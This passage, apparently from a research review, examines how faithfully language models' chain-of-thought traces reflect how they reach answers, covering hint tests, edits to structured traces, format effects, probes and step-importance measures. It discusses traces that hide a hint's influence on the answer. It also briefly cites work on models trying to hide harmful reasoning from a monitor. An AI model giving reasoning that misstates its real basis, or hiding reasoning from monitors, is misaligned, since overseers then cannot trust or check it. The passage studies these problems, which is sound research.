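| Omni-MATH-2 | Whole trace | 19.7% | 19.6% | 20.5% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Final answer | 5.5% | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Whole trace | 26.0% | 24.2% | 32.8% |

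The pattern matches their predictions, but the outline had only a small effect on the mathematics problems. When Liu and colleagues redrew the MATH graphs with another annotator, GPT-6.1 Terra, the outline raised the score for the whole trace from 19.7% to 19.8%, well within the margin of error. Confirming the answer still had an effect, with a rise from 2.8% to 4.8%.

In another condition, Liu and colleagues told the model in the prompt that the original answer was wrong, and looked only at cases where the model changed its answer. Both scores rose in the main analysis, but with GPT-6.1 Terra's graphs on MATH, the score for the whole trace hardly changed.

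Even the clearer result has another possible explanation. The private information is in the prompt, not in an earlier step, so the score can only detect it indirectly. A model that already has the answer needs its supports less, which would reduce D₂ and raise the share even if D₁ stayed the same.

The language models used as annotators drew similar graphs, with F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.95 between pairs of models. People might still draw different graphs, since language models in Beesetty's study agreed with one another but differed from people.

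#### Uncertainty and correctness

Answers with higher unfaithfulness scores tended to be more uncertain. Across all models and datasets, the rank correlation between answer unfaithfulness and the spread of the model's answer probabilities ranged from 0.33 to 0.80. Easy questions may explain part of this correlation, because the model gives its answer a high probability with or without the unlinked steps, so both values are low. The correlation was weaker, and sometimes negative, for steps further from the answer. Unfaithfulness of the whole trace had no clear relationship with uncertainty about the answer.

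Neither score was consistently related to correctness. For Qwen3-30B, wrong answers had slightly lower answer unfaithfulness than correct ones on both mathematics sets, but higher on the Wikipedia questions. This is unsurprising, since a faithful trace can be wrong.

Liu and colleagues also tried to train models to be more faithful, with little success. On MATH, a smaller Qwen model scored 17.3% before training and 19.8% after ordinary training on its own correct solutions. Adding their faithfulness objective gave 19.7%, and also removing detours from the training examples gave 18.3%.

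#### Without a required format

Most of these results come from fixed-format traces, but Liu and colleagues repeated the tests on free-form traces from Qwen3-30B on MATH. They removed the required fields, kept a line for the final answer, and had DeepSeek V4 Pro split the text into steps without changing the words. Confirming the answer raised answer unfaithfulness from 9.2% to 18.5%, while the score for the whole trace again stayed about the same. Telling the model that its answer was wrong raised the score for the whole trace from 26.0% to 38.1%, but the change in answer unfaithfulness was within the margin of error.

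Answer unfaithfulness still correlated with uncertainty, at 0.48. Unlike in the formatted traces, steps far from the answer also had a positive correlation, of about 0.2. The method therefore works on free text for this model and dataset, although not every finding is the same. The free-form scores are higher than the fixed-format ones, but the runs differ in their questions and in how they divide the text, so the gap alone doesn't show that the format made the model more faithful.

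### Matching a person's reasoning

If a model's steps match reference reasoning, that is evidence that they are correct or convincing, but not that they are faithful. A model that remembered the answer, £8, could write the same steps as a teacher. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human-provided correct answers to evaluate faithfulness, because this favours what a model should have done over what it did.

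Comparison with reference reasoning can even count against a faithful trace. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* found that the steps that most influenced a model's prediction did not seem plausible to people. A researcher who kept only the steps people approved of could discard some of the most influential ones.

Some benchmarks use "faithfulness" for other properties. *C2-Faith* (2026) uses it for whether steps are structurally valid and complete, and builds its test cases from the human step ratings in PRM800K. *FaithformBench* (2026) uses it for how well a translation into formal mathematics preserves the original step. Both properties are useful to measure, but neither score shows whether the model used the step.

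*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) analyses a benchmark that labels faithfulness and correctness separately, which gives four types of trace. The benchmark's documentation did not match its data on which codes meant a correct answer, so the paper determined this from the models' answers. Anyone who relied on the documentation would have confused faithful traces that reached wrong answers with those that reached right ones.

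#### When the answer reveals the steps

Known steps can be evidence of faithfulness if a model could not have reached the answer without them. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, use tasks designed so that the output reveals the intermediate steps. *CoT Faithfulness Annotation Guidelines* gives an example in which a model starts at point A on a small map and must always follow the outgoing path with the lowest number until it can go no further. The correct route is A to C to B to D. If the model answers D, it must have taken these steps, and researchers can look for them in its trace.

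In this example, a model that wrongly went straight from A to B would also end at D, so the right answer doesn't prove that it visited C. The tasks need to rule out such shortcuts before their labels can count as ground truth.

Other labels come from a stricter hint test. Under the guidelines for hint-based tasks, the hint is always wrong and implausible, such as a professor naming Michael Phelps as the top medal winner at the 1988 Olympics. A model that gives this answer almost certainly got it from the hint. To count as faithful, a step must state or clearly imply that the model is choosing the answer because of the hint, not just mention the hint. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) used 1,016 of the hint traces from this benchmark, 87.5% of which were labeled "unfaithful".

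Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested existing measures of faithfulness on 3,066 labelled traces from ten models, and most did little better than chance. They report AUROC, the probability that a measure ranks a random faithful example above a random unfaithful one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best measure for whole traces scored 0.70, and the best for single steps scored 0.59.

These results support Parcalabescu and Frank's doubts more strongly than disagreement between tests does. They aren't conclusive, because the hint-based labels count an explanation as unfaithful if it omits the hint, an assumption that Zaman and Srivastava reject. A test could accurately measure whether the answer depends on the text and still score badly against those labels.

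### A trace that passes one test and fails another

Suppose the pens prompt adds that a professor thinks the answer is £10. Without this sentence the model answers £8. With it, the model writes:

> 12 pens is 5 groups of 3. 5 × 2 = 10. So £10.

An experimenter changes "5 groups" to "4 groups", deletes the rest and lets the model continue. The model writes "4 × 2 = 8. So £8", even though the professor's opinion is still in the prompt.

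The trace passes the editing test because the answer changes to match the edited text. It fails the hint test because the professor's opinion changed the answer and the trace doesn't mention it. Both results are correct, since the trace accurately shows how the model got from five groups to £10 but not why it counted five groups. An engineer could use the trace to find and fix the step that produced the wrong answer, but an auditor who relied on it would mistake the professor's influence for a counting error.

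## Does a required format make a model's reasoning more faithful?

A required format makes it easier to test whether a model's answer follows from its written reasoning. Many developers also expect a format to make the answer depend more reliably on that reasoning. If a model fills in a checklist before it grades an exam answer, a teacher can correct one entry and expect the grade to change. This works only if the model bases the grade on the checklist. It could instead choose a grade while reading the exam answer and then fill in the checklist to match.

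### Editing the structure

*Breaking the Chain* applies the editing test to four tasks in which a fixed rule computes the answer from the structure, as in the pens form.

| Benchmark | Task | Structure the model writes | Rule that gives the answer | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Grade a student's chemistry answer | A checklist of 6–8 true-or-false items | Count the true items | Flip items |
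| AVeriTeC | Decide whether a claim is supported or refuted | Answers to 1–7 yes-or-no questions | Derive the verdict from the answers | Flip answers |
| TabFact | Check a statement against a table | A query in a small formal language | Run the query | Swap columns or operators |
| CRUXEval | Predict what a short Python function returns | The value of each variable, line by line | Finish the calculation from those values | Change a value |

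In one example from the paper, a function adds 1 to its input, stores the result as y and returns twice y. For an input of 3, the model writes y = 4 and answers 8. The experimenters change the line to y = 7, place the edited trace at the start of the model's reply and let the model write only the final answer. The model should now answer 14 if it uses the trace, but if it answers 8 again, it has probably worked out the result from the function itself.

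Let m be the structure the model writes, y its answer and C the fixed rule, so that C(m) is the answer the structure implies. After the edit, the structure is m\* and the new answer is y\*. The researchers measure consistency before editing, and then consistency both before and after:

F_ID = (1/N) Σ 1[C(m) = y]

F_Strong = (1/N) Σ 1[C(m) = y and C(m\*) = y\*]

The sums run over N examples, and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A model that answers 8 and then 14 counts towards both measures, while one that answers 8 both times counts only towards F_ID. The researchers treat a large gap between the measures as a sign that models only appeared to rely on their structures.

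They tested twelve models from the Qwen, Llama, Falcon and Gemma families. These are the averages across all twelve, with gaps calculated before rounding:

| Benchmark | Consistent before the edit (F_ID) | Consistent after the edit | Consistent both times (F_Strong) | Gap between F_ID and F_Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 63% | 58% | 46% | 18 points |
| AVeriTeC | 70% | 55% | 46% | 24 points |
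| TabFact | 29% | 48% | 22% | 7 points |
| CRUXEval | 46% | 30% | 23% | 24 points |

The paper reports an average gap of about 18–23 points on the three benchmarks other than TabFact, which matches the results when the largest model, Qwen3-235B, is excluded.

The gap overstates the problem because F_Strong requires a model to be consistent both before and after the edit. Suppose a model always takes its grade from the checklist but miscounts at random one time in five. It will be consistent 80% of the time before the edit and 80% after, but only 64% of the time on both. The gap is then 16 points, even though the model relies entirely on its checklist.

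Comparing consistency before and after the edit avoids this. Consistency fell by only 6 points on RiceChem. It rose on TabFact, possibly because many of the queries the models wrote themselves would not run. The drops on AVeriTeC (15 points) and CRUXEval (16 points) are better evidence that models ignored the structure.

Both of those tasks give a model another way to reach the answer. On AVeriTeC, the eleven models tested without a checklist averaged 82% accuracy, so they could usually judge a claim directly from the evidence. On CRUXEval, a model that is good at code can work out the function's output without relying on the written trace. Qwen3-235B was the most accurate model on that benchmark, and its answers matched its own traces 74% of the time but the edited traces only 17% of the time. Llama-3.1 70B was less accurate, and its answers matched 47% of the edited traces. A model's agreement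 with its own structure is therefore weak evidence that it used the structure, especially when the model is strong enough to do without it.

### Corrections and counterfactual edits

Some edits were corrections, which replaced a wrong structure with the right one. The others were counterfactual edits, which put an error into a structure the model had got right. Most models followed the counterfactual edits more often than the corrections. Corrections would be more useful to a doctor or teacher, who would edit a checklist to fix a mistake.

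The researchers could only correct structures that a model had got wrong. Those probably came from harder examples, which might explain why models followed corrections less often than edits that introduced errors. A careful model might reject an edit that contradicts the question, but that can't explain the difference, because a corrected structure agrees with the question. A fairer comparison would apply both kinds of edit to the same examples, giving the model the right structure in one run and a new wrong one in another.

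In one of the paper's worked examples, Qwen-3 8B marked four RiceChem checklist items as true but gave the student a 6. The paper describes the checklist as supporting a 6, although the stated rule would give a 4. When the researchers supplied the correct checklist, with two true items, the model answered 2, exactly following the correction. By the stated rule, the example would still fail F_Strong because the model's first score didn't match its own checklist.

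### Tools, instructions and training

The researchers tried three ways to make models follow the structure, and the most effective was to have a program compute the rule. The model still wrote the checklist, query or trace, but then passed it to the program, whose output became the answer. The gap fell below 3 points in most combinations of the eight models and four benchmarks. Two small models still had large gaps on RiceChem (26 points for Gemma-2 2B and 18 for Falcon-3 3B), apparently because they had trouble writing the checklist as valid input for the program.

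The researchers conclude that much of the original gap arose because the rule was hard to compute. For CRUXEval, they conclude instead that the stronger models had been bypassing the trace. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the program does the computation and also prevents the model from answering directly from the question. A better test would hide the student's answer and give the model only the edited checklist. A model that still gave the wrong grade would be unable to count the items, while one that now gave the right grade had probably been relying on the student's answer.

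Delegating the rule also reduced average accuracy on three of the benchmarks. It fell from 49% to 28% on TabFact and from 40% to 30% on CRUXEval. The program computes whatever the structure implies, so a model can no longer write a faulty query and still give the right answer.

Stronger instructions had mixed effects. The most forceful version told the model to treat the structure as the ultimate truth, even against common sense. For Qwen-3 8B, this raised F_Strong from 52% to 63% on RiceChem, lowered it from 31% to 21% on AVeriTeC and left it at 30% on CRUXEval. The researchers describe the benefits of prompting as limited, but some larger models gained more. On AVeriTeC, F_Strong rose from 50% to 76% for Qwen-3 32B and from 59% to 75% for Llama-3.1 70B, but fell from 10% to 1% for Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-235B's accuracy also fell to zero, so it may have stopped giving answers in a form the researchers'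 program could read.

Finally, the researchers trained two models on pairs of replies to edited structures. In each pair, the preferred reply followed the edit and the other kept the original answer. The table shows F_Strong before and after this training.

| Benchmark | Qwen-3 8B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 52% → 73% | 27% → 29% |
| AVeriTeC | 31% → 29% | 26% → 29% |
| TabFact | 19% → 26% | 17% → 18% |
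| CRUXEval | 30% → 37% | 22% → 34% |

Only one of these gains is large, and the second largest, Llama's on CRUXEval, varied widely between training runs. On AVeriTeC, Qwen's accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and its consistency before editing rose from 72% to 93%, but it was no more likely to be consistent both before and after the edit. A developer who checked only whether verdicts matched checklists would have thought the training had worked.

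All twelve models are open, nine have 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the researchers switched off Qwen 3's reasoning mode. The results therefore don't show how a current reasoning model would behave if it wrote a long free-form trace before filling in the form. The larger models' behaviour on CRUXEval suggests that greater ability alone would not solve the problem.

### A format that a program can audit

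In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make a different case for structure. They want to detect when a model departs from a prescribed procedure, such as the scoring rules for a medical risk calculator. They trained a model to write its reasoning in a Python-like style, as a series of named steps, each with its inputs and outputs. For the pens problem, such a trace might contain `count_groups(12, 3) → 4` and `total_price(4, 2) → 8`. The model writes the outputs itself, without a program running the steps, so it can use steps that would be hard to program, such as "find the patient's blood pressure in the notes".

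The names and inputs let a program audit the trace. If a step lists five scoring rules and the trace contains only four rule-evaluation steps, the model has skipped a rule. Leng and colleagues wrote such audits by hand for rule-based and formula-based medical calculations. They then compared the accuracy of traces that passed the audits with the accuracy of those that failed.

| Calculation | Audit | Traces that failed | Accuracy when failed | Accuracy when passed |
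|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | One evaluation step for each rule | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
| Rules | Rule scores added correctly | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |
| Formulas | Written arithmetic is correct | 49.0% | 84% | 83% |

For the rule-based calculations, a failed audit was a useful sign that the answer might be wrong. But the skipped rule may not have caused the error, because a long or confusing patient note could lead the model both to skip a rule and to get the answer wrong. Leng and colleagues also built statistical models of typical sequences of steps, and found that these could flag probable errors too.

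The result for formulas is harder to explain. Almost half the traces contained incorrect arithmetic, but their final answers were as accurate as those in the other traces. Some of the errors may have been too small to matter, since the benchmark accepts answers within a set tolerance. The final answer may also not have depended on the arithmetic as written. An experimenter could test this by changing a written result by more than the tolerance and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

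Leng and colleagues identify a related problem with training. Their model first learned the format from example traces, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in the right format. A model that skips a rule still earns the reward if the rule happens not to affect the score, so training can reinforce a procedure that would fail the audits.

The format had little effect on overall accuracy. Leng and colleagues trained a second model from the same base, Qwen2.5-7B, to reason in ordinary text. Across ten benchmarks, the structured model averaged 59.9% and the free-form one 59.1%. The structured model did better on the medical calculations (83.6% against 75.9% for formulas) and worse on GPQA's science questions (34.3% against 38.4%). The example traces came from partly different sources, so these differences may not be due to format alone.

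### Effects on accuracy and reasoning

Models that haven't had this kind of training can lose accuracy when they have to reason in a set format. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free-form answers with answers in four formats, including JSON, which puts text into named fields that software can read. The researchers tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic problems. When they requested a format in the prompt without enforcing it, average accuracy losses ranged from 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points across the models.

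They also tested constrained decoding, which enforces a format by blocking any token that would break it. This added little to the loss. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant change, 36 showed the change when the prompt only asked for the format, without constrained decoding. The models seem to reason differently when the prompt asks for a particular format.

Other findings support this. Structured responses were shorter than free-form ones in 71% of cases. When the prompt requested a format, models missed about 24% of the questions they had answered correctly in free form. Average accuracy fell only from 61.5% to 57.3%, so many other answers must have gone from wrong to right. Some answers would also change if a model answered in free form twice. Even so, the set of problems a model solves can change more than its average accuracy does, which matters to researchers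 applying findings from one format to another.

A required format sometimes improved the reasoning. On logic puzzles, a small Nemotron model tended to begin its free-form answers by filling in a table before considering all the clues, and its early mistakes led to later ones. JSON gave it a field for reasoning, which led it to work through the clues in order. Its accuracy rose, but its formatted traces would mislead anyone studying how it solves such puzzles in free text.

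#### Why the results differ between models

The three newest closed models in *The Format Tax*, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt requested a format. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found a large loss for Claude Haiku 4.5. Fan compared three prompts on 100 difficult mathematics problems: a short request to think step by step, a long JSON form, and a request for the same content as the form, such as known values and a check of each step, in ordinary prose.

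| Model | Free-form | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The prose condition shows that the longer list of demands accounts for only part of the loss. For Haiku, much of the rest came from running out of tokens before finishing, which reflects the experiment's token limit as much as the model's reasoning. GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, lost 28 points even with enough tokens to finish. The forms in *The Format Tax* were simpler, with little more than a field for reasoning and one for the answer, which could explain why Haiku could handle them.

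Fan argues that a required format harms models working near the limit of their capacity. The smaller effects on easy problems fit this explanation, but the study doesn't measure spare capacity independently. Sonnet and Haiku were almost equally accurate in free form, and only the JSON results suggest that one had more spare capacity. Fan also reports that Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, but the difference is only seven problems out of 133. Yuan and colleagues (2026), whom Fan cites, found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

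The order of the fields can matter as much as the format. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) describes a classification task whose required form contained the label definitions. Adding a reasoning field before the label raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 81.7% to 99.2%, even though the model's own reasoning mode was already on. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to answer through a function call, which in practice left it no room to reason in text, its accuracy fell to 10%.

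#### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

Fan recommends letting a model reason freely before it fills in the form, as do Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick in *The Format Tax*. In Fan's experiments, this recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. In *The Format Tax*, letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Turning on a model's reasoning mode also helped in most cases. The format rarely came up in the models' reasoning, which was longer for harder questions whatever format the answer had to take.

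This is good advice for a developer who needs correct answers in a set layout, but it changes what a researcher can learn from the form. If a model works out in free text that the pens cost £8 and then writes "groups = 4; price per group = 2; total = 8", the form summarizes reasoning the model has already done. Editing the groups field may have no effect, because the model can still read £8 in its earlier text. The researcher has to go back to the free-form trace to study how the model reached its answer.

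### Training on correct and incorrect traces

Researchers can also test whether a tidy trace produces the answer by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on new examples. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, fine-tuned two small models to write a structured trace and then answer a question about a passage. Each trace stated the type of question and the fact in the passage that answers it. One set of training examples had correct traces, while the other had traces with the wrong question type and the wrong fact, but always followed by the correct answer.

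One question asks where a man worked during his time at Haigazian University, which the passage dates to 1965–66. The correct trace identifies the relation as "during" and cites his job at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. After training on incorrect traces, a one-billion-parameter Llama model identified the relation as "overlap" and cited a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959. It then gave the correct answer, the History Museum of Armenia.

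If that model had followed its trace, it would have named the college. Across the three datasets, training on incorrect traces did not consistently reduce accuracy. Bhambri and colleagues also report that correct traces led to correct answers for only 28% of test problems. This appears to be a share of all test problems, so it depends on both how often the models wrote correct traces and how often those traces led to correct answers.

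The models could have learned the answers without using the traces. When the researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on questions and answers without traces, its accuracy on one dataset rose from 6% to 60%. A model trained with traces could also learn to answer directly from the question, while separately learning to write text in the required format. Training on wrong traces paired with right answers would encourage this, because following the trace would lead to the wrong answer. The experiment therefore shows that a model can produce an answer that doesn't depend on its trace, but it doesn't show how often models trained on ordinary data do so.

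In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) compared the structured traces with long free-form traces from DeepSeek-R1 and with summaries and explanations of those traces. They fine-tuned four models on each type and asked groups of 25 people to rate them on a five-point scale.

Training on the DeepSeek-R1 traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, but readers liked these traces least. Readers scored them lower than the correct structured traces for ease of following each step (3.46 against 4.84) and higher for mental effort (4.65 against 2.31). Training on the structured traces, whether correct or deliberately wrong, gave the lowest accuracy.

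This doesn't prove that structure makes a trace worse for training, because the DeepSeek-R1 traces were also longer and contained more working, while the structured ones only named a question type and quoted a fact. A long structured trace might have done as well. The ratings also don't measure whether a trace was faithful, even though one of the scales is named for faithfulness. Readers judged whether the reasoning had gaps and whether it agreed with the passage, which is closer to plausibility and validity.

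### Forcing the answer to depend on the trace

A structured trace is more informative when the model cannot reach the answer without it. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) argues that this dependence matters more than the format in determining whether written reasoning explains an answer. Wang thinks that in ordinary use a model does most of its reasoning in its internal states, and the text shows only part of it. The text becomes more important when the system makes the answer depend on it, for example by passing the written steps to a solver.

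Two methods from 2023 took this approach. In Lyu and colleagues' Faithful Chain-of-Thought, an interpreter computes the answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had models break a question into subquestions. According to Wang's summary, this made the reasoning more faithful and kept part of the accuracy gained from chain of thought. Decomposition can help by limiting what the model sees at each stage. If a model receives only the subquestion "How many groups of 3 are in 12?", a professor's opinion about the total price can't influence its reply.

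Wang also tested the argument by comparing methods that act on the written text, on the model's internal states, or on the amount of computation. Methods that changed internal states were the most accurate on school mathematics problems, by 1.9 points. Methods that worked through the text led by 2.3 points on questions that required a written plan for retrieving documents. Disrupting the internal states did more damage than corrupting the text on the mathematics problems, and the reverse was true on the retrieval questions.

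These differences are small, and the second result is partly built into the task. If a model can retrieve documents only through its written plan, a bad plan will hurt the answer. That dependence is also the reason to build systems this way. The tool experiments in *Breaking the Chain* give stronger evidence for the same point, since edits that had not affected strong models' answers on CRUXEval did affect them once a program computed the answer from the trace.

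A program still guarantees only the last stage, not how the model filled in the checklist or wrote the query. Most questions people ask reasoning models also have no fixed rule for deriving the answer from the written steps. The answer may still depend on those steps if the problem is too hard to solve without writing them out. Wang cites Emmons and colleagues (2025), who found that when harmful behaviour requires complex step-by-step computation, models struggle to hide it from a monitor that reads their reasoning. In those cases, even a free-form trace can be informative. The pens problem is too easy to make the answer depend on the written steps in this way, whatever their format.

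## Do the labels match what happens inside the model?

A label such as "check" could match what happens inside the model in three ways. First, the model's activations could differ between checks and other steps, so that a probe can identify the checks. Second, the checks could affect the answer. Third, the earlier steps that an annotator links to a check could be the ones the model relied on when writing it. Evidence for one of these doesn't establish the others.

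### Reading labels from activations

Bogdan and colleagues report that probes could tell their eight sentence functions apart with high accuracy. Jeong and colleagues focused on this kind of test. Their eight labels, which include recall, deduction, arithmetic and breaking a problem into parts, are based on the mathematician George Pólya's account of problem solving. GPT-5 labelled the steps in correct traces from three models, and the researchers tried to predict those labels from the models' activations.

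They first compressed the activations into the seven dimensions that best separated the labels in a set of training steps. For each label c, they then calculated a direction:

d_c = (μ_c − μ_other) / ‖μ_c − μ_other‖

Here μ_c is the average activation of the training steps with that label, and μ_other is the average for all other training steps. To score a new step, they measured how far its activation lies along this direction. A step scores high for recall if its activation resembles the average for recall steps more than the average for the other steps.

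The probes worked well, with a mean AUROC across labels of 0.895 to 0.937 for the three models (guessing gives 0.5) when the researchers averaged the activations over each step. The middle layers usually gave the best results. Without retraining, probes trained on Qwen3-8B's original traces also worked on its traces for other mathematics and science questions, with scores of 0.948 and 0.938.

### Does the probe detect only wording?

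A probe could find arithmetic steps and final answers from their vocabulary alone, since arithmetic steps contain digits and final answers often begin with "therefore". It could also rely on position, since models tend to restate the problem first and give the answer last. Jeong and colleagues therefore trained some classifiers on only the words in each step, without their order, and others on only the step's position in the trace.

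| Model | AUROC from position | AUROC from words | AUROC from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

The activations contain information that a word count misses, but counting words already gives a fairly good prediction.

Further controls point the same way:

- **Misleading vocabulary.** On steps containing words typical of a different label, the Qwen3-8B probe still scored 0.919.
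- **Matched pairs.** The researchers compared each step with one that had similar words but a different label, and with one that had different words but the same label. The probe scores tended to follow the label. The result was clear for five of the eight labels, but not for recall, algebra or arithmetic.
- **Digits and symbols.** Among steps made up mostly of mathematical notation, the score for arithmetic was 0.816. This test had only 49 steps, ten of them arithmetic.
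- **Shared words.** Common words such as "so" and "the" had similar activations in the early layers whatever the label of the step. In the middle layers, their activations differed by label.

These controls make it unlikely that the probes detect only vocabulary. But they can't show that the probes detect more than the text's meaning, because GPT-5 assigned every label by reading the text. A model that understands its own writing might represent "this is a calculation" whether or not the calculation contributes to the answer. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that their labels approximate functions expressed in the text, not hidden cognitive states. So when they conclude that models maintain a "faithful representational correspondence" between the two, they aren't claiming faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

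The probes also recognised a step's type when the model had got the step wrong. In traces with incorrect answers, the mean AUROC was 0.955 for steps containing a factual error and 0.971 for similar steps without one. A probe would probably still classify "4 × 2 = 9" as arithmetic. A probe for step type should behave this way, but this makes it little help in finding mistakes.

In another experiment, Jeong and colleagues prevented the first token of a step from drawing on the 30 tokens before it. The score for the step's label fell by an average of 0.44, so the model's representation of a step depends partly on what comes before it. The same intervention did not lower scores for a probe trained on the functions, such as questions and assertions, of passages in a Harry Potter novel. But that probe was much less accurate to begin with, so its scores had less room to fall.

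To find out whether a model uses a representation, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the model's output changes. Zhang and colleagues did this with their direction for reflection. Venhoff and colleagues (2025), whose sentence functions Bogdan and colleagues adopted, found directions that steer planning and backtracking. These experiments show that a direction chosen with the help of labels can influence what a model writes, but not whether a particular plan or check affected the answer.

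### How much one step changes the answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure the importance of a step by its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the question and the trace so far, and a is the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model will reach a given final answer if it continues from s. Q(s, a) is the probability that it will reach that answer if it continues after writing a. Most of their analyses use the answer the model originally reached, whether or not it was correct.

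Du and colleagues estimated these probabilities by having the model continue the trace 50 times from each point. Suppose the pens trace stops after "12 pens is 4 groups of 3", and 45 of 50 continuations end at £8. If 49 of 50 end at £8 after the model also writes "4 × 2 = 8", that step has an estimated advantage of 0.98 − 0.90 = 0.08.

One trace for a competition geometry problem contains two similar self-checks. In the first, the model writes, "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", and says it will check again. The probability of reaching its final answer did not change. Later it writes, "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", and finds a sign error. This step raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%. Du and colleagues say the two steps look equally important from the text alone. That is slightly exaggerated, since the second step names a specific possible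 error, but a reader would have no good reason to expect such a large difference.

#### Separating real changes from noise

Du and colleagues calculate that comparing two neighbouring positions in a trace, with 50 continuations at each, reliably detects only changes of about 28 percentage points or larger, and that detecting a 10-point change would take about 392 continuations at each position. With hundreds of steps in a trace, separate comparisons would also produce many false alarms.

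They instead looked for places where the probability moved from one stable level to another. When the probability stays about the same for 25 steps, they can combine 25 × 50 = 1,250 continuations to estimate that level. They call a step consequential if there is at least a 95% chance that it changed the probability by more than 10 points and they can trace the change to that step alone.

To test this method, they used half of the continuations to choose the consequential steps and the other half to check them. Between 97% and 99% of the steps passed the check, compared with 10–36% of those chosen by comparing neighbouring points. The method still misses many smaller changes, and in simulations it detected only about half of 15-point jumps. In 81% of simulations where the probability rose steadily over five steps, it wrongly attributed the change to a single step.

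#### Necessary steps with no advantage

A step can be necessary for an answer and still have an advantage close to zero. If the model would almost always write "4 × 2 = 8" at that point, V(s) already includes the benefit of writing it. Du and colleagues derive a formula for comparing a step only with the alternatives to it:

A_alternatives = A / (1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the model would have written the same step anyway. If p is 0.9 in the pens example, the difference is 0.08 / 0.1 = 0.80. The model reaches £8 in 98% of continuations with the step but in 18% of those with a different step. The step has a large effect on the answer, but its 8-point advantage is below the 10-point threshold.

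Du and colleagues did not measure this second quantity, because that would have meant deciding when two differently worded steps count as the same. They accept that advantage assigns no credit to a step the model was certain to write. This property is useful for finding the points where a trace could have gone another way.

It also affects how to read a broader finding by Du and colleagues. When Qwen3-1.7B used its thinking mode, the share of responses in which a correct answer was likely from start to finish rose from 24% to 61%. They conclude that more problems were "effectively solved before the response begins". But the probability at the start depends on the reasoning the model is about to write. A model that always works out 4 × 2 correctly in writing would have a high probability from the first step, even if it couldn't answer without writing out the steps first.

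The same caution applies to their version of the hint test. Qwen3-1.7B judged whether the people who wrote 100 online posts were in the wrong, with and without a line saying that an expert thought they were not. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the line to 15% with it. With the line, the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time. In most of these responses, no single step made a large difference to the answer, not even a step that mentioned the expert. A trace could therefore pass the hint test by mentioning the hint, even if the mention had little effect on the answer.

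### Which labels mark important steps?

The answer depends on how researchers measure importance. Bogdan and colleagues compared several measures on 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model.

For their simplest measure, they interrupted the model before and after a sentence, made it answer immediately 100 times at each point, and compared the two sets of answers. Active computation sentences had the largest effect on the answers, which makes sense because a calculation often supplies the number the model needs.

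For their main measure, counterfactual importance, they let the model finish its reasoning. They generated 100 continuations that kept the original sentence and 100 that started just before it. From the second set, they kept only those in which the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning, then measured how much the final answers differed between the two groups. Plan generation and uncertainty management now scored higher than active computation. If a plan leads the model to do a calculation, this measure attributes most of the effect to the plan, because once the plan is written, the model would usually do the calculation anyway.

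In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. Its early reasoning leads towards 20, which is wrong. Its thirteenth sentence is a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, then rises sharply. Forcing the model to answer right after this sentence doesn't reveal the sentence's importance, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

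Bogdan and colleagues also examined the model's attention weights and found "receiver heads", components that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. These heads attended most to sentences labeled as planning, uncertainty management or self-checking, and least to those labeled as active computation. Sentences that received more of this attention tended to have more effect on later sentences, but the correlation was only 0.22. A sentence's position in the trace also affects its attention score, so the differences between labels may not come only from what the sentences do.

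Du and colleagues used almost the same labels and had a small version of GPT-5.4 assign them. They then calculated what share of the steps with each label were consequential.

| Measure | Model | Labels with the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on an immediate answer (Bogdan and colleagues) | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Active computation |
| Counterfactual importance (Bogdan and colleagues) | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Plan generation, uncertainty management |
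| Share of consequential steps, correct answers (Du and colleagues) | Qwen3-1.7B, thinking off | Uncertainty management, self-checking |
| Share of consequential steps, correct answers (Du and colleagues) | Qwen3-1.7B, thinking on | Active computation, uncertainty management |
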